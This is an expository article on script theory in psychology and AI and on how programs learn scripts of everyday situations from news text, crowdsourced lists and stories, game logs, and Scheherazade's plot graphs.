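# Learning scripts of everyday social situations from crowdsourced stories

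## What a script is

In psychology and artificial intelligence, a script is a person's knowledge of how a familiar situation, such as a visit to a restaurant or a dentist, normally unfolds, including who takes part and the order of events. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the idea at Yale University in the mid-1970s, while trying to make computers understand stories. For a long time researchers wrote scripts for their programs by hand. Since the late 2000s several groups have had programs learn scripts from data instead, including short stories that people are paid to write online for this purpose. Scheherazade, a system that Boyang Li and colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, learns its scripts from such stories.

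Readers need a script to understand even a very short story, such as "John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna. Later he paid and left." The story doesn't mention eating, but readers will assume that John ate the lasagna, even though he could have paid for it and carried it home. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) uses a nearly identical story to explain this problem. Writers leave out what readers can supply, partly to avoid being tedious, so readers need organised knowledge to fill in the missing events. If John later turns up with tomato stains on his shirt, readers can use the same knowledge to explain them.

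### The restaurant script

Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, distinguished scripts, which cover mundane situations, from plans, which cover novel ones. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, Schank defined a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". The actions form a causal chain, in which each one creates the conditions for the next. His example of a story that needs a plan is about a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and goes to get some arsenic. No script covers this situation, so the reader has to work out the man's goal and how arsenic could serve it, whereas following a script doesn't require such reasoning.

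Schank also noted that ordinary language can show when people are using a script. Once John has gone into a restaurant, a story can mention "the waitress" or "the chef" without introducing them, because the script includes both roles and the reader has already filled them.

Schank and Abelson set out the theory at length in their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*. Its restaurant script, as Bower and colleagues adapted it, has these parts:

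| Part | In the restaurant script |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, exiting |

The four scenes contain 24 actions, some as small as the waitress walking over to the cook. The eating scene has only three: the cook gives the food to the waitress, she brings it to the customer, and the customer eats it. In the story about John, the word "restaurant" brings the whole script to mind. John takes the customer's role, lasagna takes the place of the food, and the script supplies the eating and everything else between ordering and paying.

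A script needs some condition for when it applies. Schank called the words and states that activate a script "headers", such as "restaurant", "diner" or a character's hunger. They work only in the right context, so a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not lead a reader to expect a menu. A script can also contain alternative paths. A customer may order from a waiter or, in a cafeteria, take the food directly, and may pay the cashier or the waitress. In Schank's account, such paths separate and then meet again at a few crucial points, which for a restaurant are the eating and the payment. The plot graph, the form in which Scheherazade stores a script, also allows for alternatives. For larger differences, the Yale group used "tracks", versions of one script for different kinds of establishment. A hamburger chain and an expensive restaurant both seat, feed and charge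 their customers, but they differ in price, staff and whether customers order before or after sitting down.

### SAM

The Yale group tested the theory by building SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that paraphrased short stories, summarised them or answered questions about them. One component translated each English sentence into a notation with a small set of basic acts, so that walking into a restaurant and coming into it from the subway both matched the same pattern, a customer moving inside. A second component, the script applier, searched the scripts for that pattern, then looked for a match to the next sentence later in the same script. It filled the gap between the two matches with a default path, the events that the programmers had marked as ones to assume when a story leaves out that part of the script.

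One test story closely resembles the one about John and his lasagna. A hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders a lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention eating or paying the bill, but SAM summarized it as John going to a restaurant and eating a lobster, and when asked whether he had paid the bill, it answered that he had. SAM also had paths for visits that go wrong. Given a story in which John sits down in a restaurant, gets mad and leaves, it produced a paraphrase in which no waiter had come to his table. The longest story the group had tried by 1975 was nine sentences long. In it, a man takes a bus to New York, loses his money to a pickpocket on the subway, eats lasagna and cannot pay. In about eight minutes of computing, SAM expanded the story into 56 main events and traced the unpaid bill back to the theft.

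All of this rested on three regular scripts, for riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant. The group had simplified them so that each assumed a single main character, and the restaurant script had no separate tracks for hamburger chains or grand restaurants. The group described the scripts as recording what middle-class Americans commonly take to happen. SAM is good evidence that a script is enough to fill the gaps in a story that fits it. Because programmers wrote its scripts, SAM is no evidence that people carry scripts in their heads.

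### What people list and what they misremember

If script theory is right, people from one culture should largely agree on what happens in a familiar situation, and they should use that knowledge when they read. The psychologist Bower and his colleagues tested both predictions.

The researchers asked a class of 161 Stanford undergraduates to each list, in order, about 20 common actions for one of five situations: attending a lecture, visiting a doctor, shopping for groceries, eating at a fancy restaurant, or getting up and off to school. An earlier version of the task had asked for a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures or describe their frustration in the waiting room. Their answers agreed only after the instructions asked for stereotypical actions.

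The students' lists agreed closely. Those who described a restaurant visit mentioned 730 actions in all, and only four of these came from one student alone. The doctor's visit had the most actions mentioned by only one student, 36 out of 528. When the researchers split each group in half and compared how often the two halves mentioned each action, the correlations ran from .80 to .88. Some of this agreement arose because the researchers merged paraphrases and synonyms before counting. They also noted that Stanford undergraduates are a homogeneous group.

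The lists also show that a script has no clear boundary. Bower and colleagues counted an action as part of the script if at least a quarter of the students mentioned it, a cutoff they placed at a gap in the data and called lenient. This left 22 to 25 actions for each situation. For the restaurant, only six were in the most frequently mentioned group: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Bower and colleagues compared a script to a fuzzy concept, with many characteristic features and few if any defining ones, and remarked that a person can be in the middle of a restaurant visit without eating. This is in tension with Schank's claim that eating is one of the points that define the situation.

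A second experiment supported the division into scenes. Thirty students read ten stories about routine activities and marked where one part ended and the next began, without being told how many parts there were. They agreed almost perfectly, with correlations between halves of the group ranging from .94 to .99. In the restaurant story, the breaks fell after the arrival, after sitting down, after ordering, when the dinner came and at the end of the meal.

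For the memory experiments, the researchers wrote short stories that each told only part of a script. In one, John feels bad, decides to see the doctor, checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines, undresses at the nurse's request, gets a prescription and goes home. The story does not mention him arriving at the office or having his blood pressure taken. Eighteen students read 18 such stories, did something else for 20 minutes, and then wrote down each story as exactly as they could, given only its title. When they had read one story from a script, they recalled on average about three actions from the story and 0.8 that belonged to the script but were not in the story. These unread actions made up 19% of what they wrote down. The share was 31% when they had also read a second story of the same kind, such as one about a dentist, and 28% when they had read a third.

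Another 45 students took a recognition test instead. Half an hour after reading the stories, they rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). With one story per script, sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91, and plausible but false sentences 1.71. With three stories per script, the unstated actions rose to 4.81. The single-story average of 3.91 is just below the middle of the scale, which suggests that students were unsure whether they had read the unstated actions, although it could also reflect a mix of confident yeses and confident noes. Either way, they rejected these actions less firmly than other false sentences.

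In the remaining experiments, people who read a script's actions in scrambled order tended to recall them in the usual order, and readers remembered deviations that affected the character's goal better than routine actions. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites Bower and colleagues and two other studies, from 1979 and 1980, for the finding that people recall or falsely recognise highly typical actions that a text never stated. By 1985, when Abbott, Black and Smith published *The Representation of Scripts in Memory*, researchers could take it as established that people know the usual actions and their order, and use this knowledge to fill gaps in a narrative and predict what comes next.

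### Schank's revision

Reading a second story, about Bill at the dentist, made readers surer of something about John in the first. Bower and colleagues therefore rejected a model in which a reader stores each story as a separate, complete copy of the script, because reading about Bill would then have no effect on what readers believed about John. In the model they preferred, a reader records each story's stated actions separately but also leaves a trace on the general script, which all stories of the same kind share.

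Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, saw the result as a problem for his own theory. He had thought that scripts grew out of particular kinds of experience, so people would have one script for dentists and another for doctors, which didn't explain why they mixed them up. A broader script for visits to any health professional would explain the confusion, but he doubted that the broadening would stop there. People might also confuse a visit to the dentist with a visit to an accountant, though nobody had tested this, and a script for office visits in general would be odd.

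Schank's answer was that a reader builds the parts of a dentist script when a story calls for them, from knowledge held at several levels of memory, rather than retrieving a stored list of events. The lowest level holds particular visits, which fade unless something notable happened. The second holds facts peculiar to dentists, such as the X-ray machine and the special chair. The third holds how visits to professionals usually go, with a waiting room, an assistant and a bill, and the top level holds how one gets other people to solve one's problems. Schank named the structures at the third level Memory Organization Packets, or MOPs. Under this scheme, a person needs to learn about waiting rooms only once. It also explains the confusions, because whatever happens in the waiting room is stored with other waiting rooms and loses its connection with the dentist.

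Most later work on learning scripts by computer did not follow him in this. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) set out the method behind Scheherazade in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*. They take their idea of a script from the 1977 book and learn a separate script for each situation, so a program of this kind that has learned about waiting in line at the cinema has to learn it again for the fast-food restaurant.

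### The cost of writing scripts by hand

Whichever version of the theory is right, a program has to get its scripts from somewhere. SAM's restaurant script took up about 64,000 characters, even though it was simplified. Li and colleagues report that a simple 2007 model of behaviour in a restaurant uses 87 rules, while a 2010 game about a high-school prom needs more than 5,000 to capture the social dynamics. The prom game has to cover friendships and rivalries as well as a sequence of events, so comparing the two counts doesn't reveal how fast the effort grows. They do show why systems of this kind stayed within a few narrow settings. Li's doctoral thesis, *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (2015), identifies the effort of writing knowledge by hand as the limit on how far such systems can grow.

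The psychologists had faced the same difficulty. Bower and colleagues needed scripts for 27 kinds of story for their memory experiments. They estimated that each list of actions would require about 30 people, judged this impractical, and had one of the experimenters and a colleague write the scripts instead.

Li and colleagues proposed crowdsourcing as a way around this. Crowdsourcing means giving a task, usually one that computers do badly, to many anonymous people over the web, often in pieces that an untrained person can finish quickly. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such small jobs. Each worker received the name of a situation, such as a visit to a fast-food restaurant or a date at the cinema, and wrote a short story about how it typically goes. A program then combined many of these stories into one script.

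Li and colleagues asked workers for stories instead of rules because almost anyone can tell a story, while few people can write formal rules or edit a complicated diagram, and a larger pool of possible workers keeps the price down. They expected stories to suit experts too, since experts often cannot put what they know into rules but can describe cases. For a rare situation such as a submarine accident, experts may be the only people with a story to tell.

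The method is close to the first experiment of Bower and colleagues, but with paid strangers instead of psychology students, and the instructions matter just as much. It also depends on what people think is worth writing down. For example, the Stanford students wrote that a diner ate his soup but didn't mention the spoon.

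## Where programs have found scripts: news text, lists of steps, game logs and stories

Other researchers looked for alternatives to writing scripts by hand before Li and colleagues did. From 2007 onwards, they had programs learn scripts from news articles, short lists of what people do in a situation, and the records of an online game. These sources differ in how much of an everyday activity they describe explicitly and in how hard it is for a program to recognise the same event in two descriptions.

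### News text

*Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) described a program that learned sequences of events from about a million news articles. The articles did not need to be labeled or sorted by topic. The program followed one person, the protagonist, through each article, on the assumption that verbs about the same person probably belong to the same story. Existing software parsed the sentences and worked out which names and pronouns referred to the same person.

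An event in this system is a verb and the protagonist's grammatical role, such as "convicted" with the protagonist as its object. The role matters because when one person pushes another, the person pushed is usually the one who falls. A narrative event chain is a set of events that share a protagonist, with links showing which events come before others.

The program also had to decide which verbs belong in the same chain. Some verbs, such as "said", appear with almost everyone in the news, so a plain count of shared people would connect them to everything. Chambers and Jurafsky used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two events share a person with how often chance predicts that they would:

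PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two events share a person, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each event alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of articles mentions 10,000 people. Courts convict 100 of them and sentence 200, and 40 people are in both groups. If the two events were unrelated, the overlap would be about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 people. The overlap of 40 is 20 times as large, so the score is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. Now suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 people say something, including 50 of those convicted. An overlap of 40 would be expected by chance, so the ratio is 1.25 and the score is 0.22. "Convicted" shares more people with "said" than with "sentenced", but its score with "sentenced" is much higher. The program counted pairs of events instead of people, but made the same comparison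 with chance.

The score is unreliable for rare verbs. If two verbs each occurred once among the 10,000 people, both with the same person, they would score 9.2 because of one coincidence. Chambers and Jurafsky therefore lowered the scores of rare verbs.

To extend a chain, the program scored each candidate event against every event already in the chain and added up the scores. For a protagonist who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, the highest-scoring candidates were "sentenced", "paroled", "fired", "indicted", "fined" and "denied". Most of these belong to a criminal case, but "fired" probably reflects what happens to officials and executives who get into the news for breaking the law.

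Chambers and Jurafsky tested the program with a task they called the narrative cloze, in which they removed one event from a chain and had the program guess it from the others. In one of their examples, a football player throws two interceptions, another man pulls him aside and tells him that he will start, and he completes his first two passes. The program might have to guess the throwing from the other events. Across 740 such tests, drawn from 69 articles, the program ranked the missing verb 1,160th on average among about 9,000 candidates. When it ignored the protagonist and counted verbs that occurred in the same article, the average rank was 1,826th. Following a person clearly helps, but the program's guesses were still poor. Chambers and Jurafsky meant the task only for comparing programs and did not claim that people could solve it.

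They then trained a second program to judge which of two events came first, using texts in which people had marked the timing of events. Given the true order of a chain and a random one, it identified the true order 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the 24 articles with at least ten ordered pairs of events, it was correct 89% of the time.

One of the finished chains described a prosecution, and Chambers and Jurafsky found it remarkably accurate. Another described employment. Its main events were right, but it also included being born, graduating and dying, partly in the wrong order, because the articles included obituaries. An advantage of learning from news is that no one had to specify prosecutions or careers in advance, but the program can find only the sequences that journalists write about.

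The PMI score also measures only association, whereas Schank had defined a script as a causal chain. *What is Event Knowledge Graph* (Guan, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how programs represent events, reports that later researchers argued correlation was not enough and built scripts from estimates of one event's causal effect on another.

Neither change would make the news cover more everyday routines. Regneri, Koller and Pinkal pointed out in *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010) that writers rarely spell out the events of scripts everyone shares, such as shopping. Personal writing has the same gap. In *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (2019), Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal quote a blogger's account of a meal in Hong Kong that mentions the tripe, the thousand-year-old egg, the calamari and the beer, but not sitting down, ordering, a waiter or the bill.

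### Lists of steps

Regneri and colleagues, at Saarland University in Germany, avoided this problem by collecting scripts from people directly. For each of 22 situations, they asked 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write down what typically happens, as an ordered list of 5 to 16 bullet points. They call such a list an event sequence description. The situations included scrambling eggs, where the order of events varies a lot, and weddings, where the researchers expected cultural differences. Workers skipped a situation 57 times, mostly because they didn't know how it went. The researchers discarded 15% of the 493 lists they received, for example because the worker had misunderstood the situation.

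The lists include routines that news articles leave out, but people word them very differently, and 93% of the items occurred only once. One person wrote "pay the bill" where another described listening for the total, swiping a credit card, putting it away and taking the receipt. A program had to work out which items referred to the same event before it could learn any order from the lists.

Regneri and colleagues did this with multiple sequence alignment, a method that biologists use to find corresponding parts of proteins or DNA. The program sets the lists side by side as columns and inserts gaps until similar items fall in the same row. Here is part of their alignment for a fast-food restaurant, with three of the lists cut to seven items each:

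| Row | First list | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (gap) | walk to the counter | go to counter |
| 2 | look at menu | (gap) | (gap) |
| 3 | decide what you want | (gap) | make selection |
| 4 | order at counter | place an order | place order |
| 5 | pay at counter | pay the bill | pay for food |
| 6 | (gap) | wait for the ordered food | (gap) |
| 7 | receive food at counter | get the food | pick up order |
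| 8 | take food to table | move to a table | go to table |
| 9 | eat food | eat food | consume food |

Each row stands for one event. The program looks for the arrangement with the lowest cost, which it calculates as follows:

cost = (gap cost × number of gaps) + (mismatch costs of every two items that share a row)

The table has 6 gaps and 17 pairs of items that share a row, so its cost is six gap costs plus 17 mismatch costs. Merging the first two rows would remove three gaps, but it would also pair "look at menu" with both mentions of the counter. The merge lowers the total cost only if the phrases are similar enough that the two new mismatch costs add up to less than three gap costs. The program measured similarity by comparing the verbs, subjects and objects of two phrases in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and gave the most weight to the verb. "Exit" and "leave"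 therefore have a low mismatch cost, and "exit" and "eat" have a high one. Finding the lowest-cost alignment of many lists at once takes too long, so the program aligned two lists, treated the result as a single list and added the others one at a time.

Alignment also uses an item's position in its list. "Wait in line" and "wait for my order" have the same verb, but people write one before ordering and the other after it, so the program kept them apart. It then turned the rows into a graph of events with arrows showing their order. Regneri and colleagues asked people whether one event would normally happen before another, and compared the answers with the graphs for ten situations. They used an F-score, which combines the share of a program's claims that are right with the share of true claims it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The graphs averaged 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a simpler program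 that grouped items by meaning alone and 0.90 for human raters.

Alignment can only produce a single order, because every list has to follow the rows from top to bottom. Suppose one baker writes "mix the batter, preheat the oven" and another writes the reverse. If the two mentions of mixing share a row, one mention of preheating has to go above that row and the other below it, so preheating appears as two different events. Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues made the same point with a baking example in *DeScript* in 2016, and called the fixed order a fundamental drawback of the method. Regneri and colleagues had already acknowledged that their system could neither discover nor represent events that can happen in any order, such as taking out a pan and taking out a bowl. Of the ten situations, scrambled eggs had the lowest score for order, at 0.66.

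Half of those ten situations came from OMICS, an older collection of lists that the Open Mind Initiative gathered over the web. OMICS is large, but it covers only indoor activities, some as small as opening a door. Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues built a new collection, DeScript, with about 100 lists for each of 40 situations, from washing one's hair to going to a funeral. They paid native speakers of English 20 cents per list. The lists for taking a shower were the most alike and those for renovating a room the least, which fits the researchers' view that people know less about renovation and do it in different ways.

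Wanzare and colleagues also tried to avoid the fixed order. They grouped items with a clustering program that used an item's position as evidence about its meaning, not as a strict rule. This allowed the order to vary, but the groups were less clean. One group, mostly about putting a cake in the oven, also contained "store any leftovers in the fridge". To help later programs with such cases, the researchers paid other workers to link matching items in pairs of lists. The workers' majority choice matched the trained students' choice 81% of the time.

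Modi and Titov (2014), in *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings*, ordered events without using groups or graphs. Their program represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. It combines the embeddings of a verb and the nouns that go with it into one embedding for the whole event, and calculates a single score from that. During training, the program adjusts its numbers until the earlier events in each list score higher than the later ones. It then predicts that the higher-scoring of two events comes first.

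Modi and Titov's example is a bus that lets its passengers off and then drives away. A program that only counts the order of verbs will probably put the driving first, because buses usually drive before passengers get off. A program that also uses the word "away" could get the order right. On ten situations, not all of them in the 2010 test, their program had an average F-score of 0.84 for order, compared with 0.71 for alignment. A version that used only verbs scored 0.79, so most of the gain came from ranking all events on one scale and the rest from the other words. The training data averaged only about 30 lists per situation.

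The method predicts order better than alignment does, but it is less useful for storing a script. Each event has a single score, so the program always puts one of any two events first, even if people do them in either order. The scores also can't represent the fact that a customer who pays in cash won't also pay by card, and they don't provide a list of events that another program could use to build a story.

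### Game logs

A year before Chambers and Jurafsky published their work on news, Orkin and Roy (2007) collected restaurant visits by having people act them out in *The Restaurant Game*, an online game they built at the MIT Media Laboratory. Two strangers met in a simulated restaurant, one as a customer whose goal was to have dinner and the other as a waitress whose goal was to earn money. Players typed whatever dialogue they liked but acted by clicking on objects. They could touch, pick up, examine, sit on or bite anything in the restaurant apart from the furniture. In the first four months, 3,355 people completed 5,200 games, which on average lasted ten minutes and contained about 85 actions and 40 lines of dialogue.

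Orkin and Roy had fixed the possible actions in advance, so every log records an action such as picking up a menu in the same form. A program that learns from these logs doesn't have to work out whether two phrases describe the same action, which was the main difficulty with lists of steps. The dialogue doesn't have this advantage because it is as varied as any other text. The logs also contain every action, including those that a person telling the story would skip.

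Orkin and Roy combined the games into a Plan Network, a statistical model of what people in each role usually do and say at each point. It can predict a player's next action and recognise when someone departs from the usual pattern. Some players did so on purpose, stealing the cash register or carrying the fruit bowl from the kitchen to the blender at the bar to make a margarita. Orkin and Roy found that such behaviour "washes away" statistically because ordinary visits greatly outnumber it. By 2010, more than 15,000 people had played, and *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game* (Orkin and Roy, 2010) used the learned patterns to control a virtual customer or waitress.

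Fixing the actions in advance also limits what the logs can record. The game had no actions for waving, weeping or kissing, so players who typed those commands saw no movement on the screen, and the program could not learn gestures. The players were also only acting out a meal, with no real food or money at stake. The most important limit for learning many scripts is that each new situation, such as a visit to a pharmacy or a cinema, would need its own game.

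### Stories about one situation

Stories can be collected without a game, and writers can include actions that no game designer foresaw. The Saarland group collected stories to accompany its lists of steps. In *InScript*, Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2017) asked 190 workers in the United States to describe an experience, such as a bus ride or a haircut, in at least 150 words and "as if explaining it to a child". They chose this instruction after trying several versions because it led to simple, explicit stories. They paid 50 cents per story.

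The collections differ greatly in size:

| Collection | Situations | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| OMICS | 175 | 9,044 lists |
| Regneri and colleagues | 22 | 493 lists, before checks |
| DeScript | 40 | 3,948 lists |
| InScript | 10 | 910 stories, after checks |
| Li's group | 9 | about 500 short stories |

Stories contain more than the script. In InScript, only 58% of the main verbs describe events that belong to the situation. Others describe things that could happen on any occasion, such as taking a deep breath in the bath. Computational linguistics students labelled the verbs and nouns by hand, which took about 500 hours.

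Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Aligning Script Events with Narrative Texts*, tested whether a program could do this labelling after learning the events from DeScript's lists. Its F-score was 0.54 when people had already marked the relevant verbs, and 0.48 when it also had to find them. Some errors came from wording. The lists about planting a tree used "choose" for picking a tree at the shop, while the stories mostly used other verbs. Other errors arose because bakers grease the pan, preheat the oven and prepare the ingredients in almost any order. In the library stories, some writers began by saying they had come to return a book, an event that always comes last in the lists. A program that learns from freely written stories therefore can't assume that each sentence describes the next event.

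Wanzare and colleagues later criticised crowdsourced stories as unnatural, because the stories are so explicit and each sticks to a single situation. These qualities are a weakness for research on how people normally write, but they help a program learn a script, and Li's group at Georgia Tech, led by Mark Riedl, deliberately asked for them. Unlike journalists and bloggers, workers who are given the name of one situation all write about the same thing, so the program doesn't have to find the relevant passages. The workers also know that the researchers want the ordinary events, although they still leave some out.

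The stories Li's group collected are close to lists. The workers wrote short sentences with one action each, and Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal group the collection with lists of steps. The simple sentences reduce the difficulties that Ostermann and colleagues met, but someone must name every situation in advance and pay for new stories about it. Scheherazade avoids the single order that alignment imposes by judging the order of each pair of events separately, so it can leave two events unordered when the stories disagree.

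## The plot graph

Scheherazade stores each script as a plot graph, a network of events joined by rules about how they can combine. Li defines a plot graph G as a set of five things:

G = ⟨E, P, Mx, Eo, Ec⟩

- E is the set of events that can occur in the situation.
- P is the set of precedence relations. Each one is an ordered pair of events (a, b), which means that a comes before b. Event a is then a parent of b, and b is a child of a.
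- Mx is the set of mutual exclusions, which are pairs of events that never occur in the same run of the situation.
- Eo is the set of optional events, which a run can leave out.
- Ec is the set of conditional events. A conditional event can occur only in runs that skip a particular optional event.

Drawings of the graph show precedence relations as arrows and mutual exclusions as dashed lines. The arrows can't form a loop, because an event in a loop would have to come before itself. A legal sequence is an order of events that breaks none of the graph's rules. It ends when it reaches an event with no children, or when no other event can happen.

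### A visit to a pharmacy

Li illustrates the definition with a graph of twelve events for buying medicine at a pharmacy. The links in this table are one way of joining his events that fits an ordinary visit:

| Event | Parents | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders drugs | none | |
| Pharmacist asks for prescription | Customer orders drugs | |
| Customer produces prescription | Pharmacist asks for prescription | Customer can't produce prescription |
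| Customer can't produce prescription | Pharmacist asks for prescription | Customer produces prescription |
| Pharmacist refuses to sell | Customer can't produce prescription | |
| Pharmacist checks prescription | Customer produces prescription | |
| Pharmacist delivers drugs | Pharmacist checks prescription | |
| Customer swipes a card | Pharmacist delivers drugs | Customer pays cash |
| Customer pays cash | Pharmacist delivers drugs | Customer swipes a card |
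| Customer takes the receipt | Customer swipes a card; customer pays cash | |
| Customer takes change (optional) | Customer pays cash | |
| Customer leaves | Pharmacist refuses to sell; customer takes the receipt; customer takes change | |

Every visit starts with the order and the request for a prescription, then branches. A customer without a prescription is refused and leaves. Otherwise, the visit continues through the prescription check, the delivery and the payment, which can be made in two ways. Both lead to the receipt, but only cash leads to change, and taking change is optional because the customer might pay the exact amount.

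These two sequences are legal:

1. The customer orders drugs, the pharmacist asks for a prescription, the customer produces it, the pharmacist checks it and delivers the drugs, and the customer pays cash, takes the receipt and leaves.
2. The customer orders drugs, the pharmacist asks for a prescription, the customer can't produce one, the pharmacist refuses to sell, and the customer leaves.

These two are illegal:

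1. The customer orders drugs, the pharmacist asks for a prescription, the customer produces it, the pharmacist delivers the drugs and then checks the prescription, and the customer swipes a card, takes the receipt and leaves. This breaks the precedence relation from checking to delivering.
2. The customer orders drugs, the pharmacist asks for a prescription, the customer produces it, the pharmacist checks it and delivers the drugs, and the customer swipes a card, pays cash, takes the receipt and leaves. This breaks the mutual exclusion between the two ways of paying.

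With these links, the graph has five legal sequences. One ends in a refusal, one uses a card, and three use cash: the customer takes no change, takes it before the receipt, or takes it after the receipt. "Legal" means only that a sequence follows the graph's rules. Handing over drugs without checking a prescription is illegal here because it breaks those rules, though it may also be against the law.

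### How a program generates a story

To generate a story, Scheherazade builds a legal sequence one event at a time. It treats precedence relations as requirements, so an event can happen only if each of its parents has happened, is optional, or is no longer in the graph. The program repeats three steps:

1. List every event that can happen next.
2. Choose one, either at random or by some measure of what makes a good story, and add it to the sequence.
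3. Remove every event that the chosen one excludes, and then every event that has lost all its parents through these removals.

In the pharmacy, ordering is the only event without parents, so it has to come first, and the request for a prescription comes next. The program then has two events to choose from. If it chooses "customer can't produce prescription", it removes "customer produces prescription". The check loses its only parent, so the program removes it too, followed by the delivery, both ways of paying, the receipt and the change. Leaving loses two of its three parents but stays in the graph because the third, the refusal, is still there. It becomes possible once the pharmacist has refused.

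If the customer produces a prescription and later swipes a card, the program removes paying cash and, as a result, taking change. The receipt stays because it still has one parent. When an event loses only some of its parents, it inherits the parents of the removed events, so that it keeps its place in the order.

Optional events need two more rules. Once any child of an optional event has happened, the optional event can no longer happen, so a customer who has left can't come back for the change. If an exclusion removes an optional event, its children remain because they don't depend on it.

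Conditional events solve a problem that arises when one event both precedes and excludes another. In Li's graph for a date at the cinema, "John meets Sally at the theater" excludes "go home". In the stories, couples who meet at the cinema usually say goodbye there, while those who travel together also go home together. If the graph also had a precedence relation from meeting to going home, the couple could never go home, because going home would require the meeting, which excludes it. Unless there is another route to going home, Li makes the meeting optional and going home conditional on it. The program can then include the meeting and remove going home, or skip the meeting and let the couple go home.

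*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) uses the same procedure for a game about a bank robbery. The player chooses the actions of the robber, John, and the program chooses those of the police and the bank teller, Sally. When John has approached Sally, five events can come next: he gives her a bag, he pulls out a gun, he hands her a note, she greets him, or she is scared. If he pulls out the gun, the program removes the note and several events that depend on it. It also removes the greeting, which is optional and comes before the gun. A teller is unlikely to greet a customer who is already holding a gun, but the program uses only the order of events to rule the greeting out.

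### How one graph covers a million sequences

The arrows in a plot graph work differently from those in a flow chart. Suppose arrows lead from event a to events b and c, and from both b and c to d. In a flow chart, a person follows one path, a, b, d or a, c, d. In a plot graph, d requires both b and c, so the legal sequences are a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d. Adding a mutual exclusion between b and c gives the two flow-chart paths instead. A flow chart would need second copies of b and c to allow both events in either order. Li avoids such copies partly because they would make the graph harder to learn.

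When two events have no order between them, the number of possible sequences grows quickly. If k events can happen in any order, they have

k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1

possible orders, which is 6 for three events and 3,628,800 for ten. Events that have a fixed order within two separate groups also produce many sequences, because the groups can overlap in time. With m events in one group and n in the other, there are (m + n)! / (m! × n!) ways to interleave them, or 252 for two groups of five. Alternatives such as the gun and the note add more.

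Li's bank robbery graph, which Scheherazade learned from 60 stories, has 34 events and more than a million legal sequences. An earlier version with 31 events had at least 149,148, which Li and colleagues considered well worth the work of writing 60 stories. But a high count doesn't show that a graph is good, because every precedence relation the program fails to learn allows more sequences, including some that make no sense. Li and colleagues print one sequence in which John gives Sally the bag before he shows the gun, and they suggest that a precedence relation is missing.

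A single ordered list would allow only one of these sequences, so it would take five lists to cover even the small pharmacy graph. A plot graph also avoids the duplicate events that alignment produced for baking, because preheating the oven can be one event with no arrow between it and mixing the batter. The event chains that Chambers and Jurafsky learned from news also left some events unordered, but they could not record that two events exclude each other.

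The graph can also fill gaps in a story, as SAM did. Li treats this as a question of probability. If R is the set of events that a story mentions and q is an event that it doesn't mention, then

P(q given R) = (legal sequences with q and all of R) / (legal sequences with all of R)

Suppose a story mentions only that the customer paid cash. Three legal sequences include paying cash, and two of these include taking change, so the probability that the customer took change is 2/3. This result depends on how many positions taking change can have in the order, not on how often customers need change. The formula assumes that all legal sequences are equally likely, which Li acknowledges may not be true. He suggests weighting the sequences but leaves open how to learn the weights.

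Counting the sequences also takes a long time for large graphs. Li proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every graph, and probably none exists. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Purdy and Riedl report a system that draws inferences from plot graphs much faster than the alternative they compared it with, without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Plot graphs in earlier interactive fiction

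Plot graphs are older than Scheherazade. Peter Weyhrauch used one in 1997 for *Tea for Three*, a work of interactive fiction in which the reader plays a character and affects what happens. *A Formal Game for Eliciting Story Structure from Authors* (Roberts and Hansen, 2012) explains the idea with a safe. A player can open it only after discovering it and getting the combination, so arrows lead from both events to the opening. The fiction's author decided on all the events and arrows.

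The graphs were small compared with the bank robbery graph. Roberts and Hansen's version of *Tea for Three* had 16 events and 11 precedence relations, and their version of *Anchorhead*, which Nelson and Mateas adapted in 2005, had 28 events and 30 relations. Roberts and Hansen still considered such graphs hard for authors to write, especially for people uncomfortable with mathematical structures. They proposed that a computer suggest orders of events for the author to correct. In simulations without real authors, the computer needed 102 to 175 questions to work out the graph for *Tea for Three* and 261 to 607 for *Anchorhead*.

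Nelson and Mateas had also represented alternatives, by labelling an event's parents AND if it required all of them and OR if one was enough. Li replaced these labels with mutual exclusions and argues that they are more expressive. Mutual exclusions can connect any two events, not only two parents of the same event, but they can't do everything an OR label does. If either a key or a combination opens the safe, an OR label lets the player find both. A mutual exclusion between the two would forbid that, and making both optional would let the player open the safe with neither. This matters less for the pharmacy, where a customer normally pays only once.

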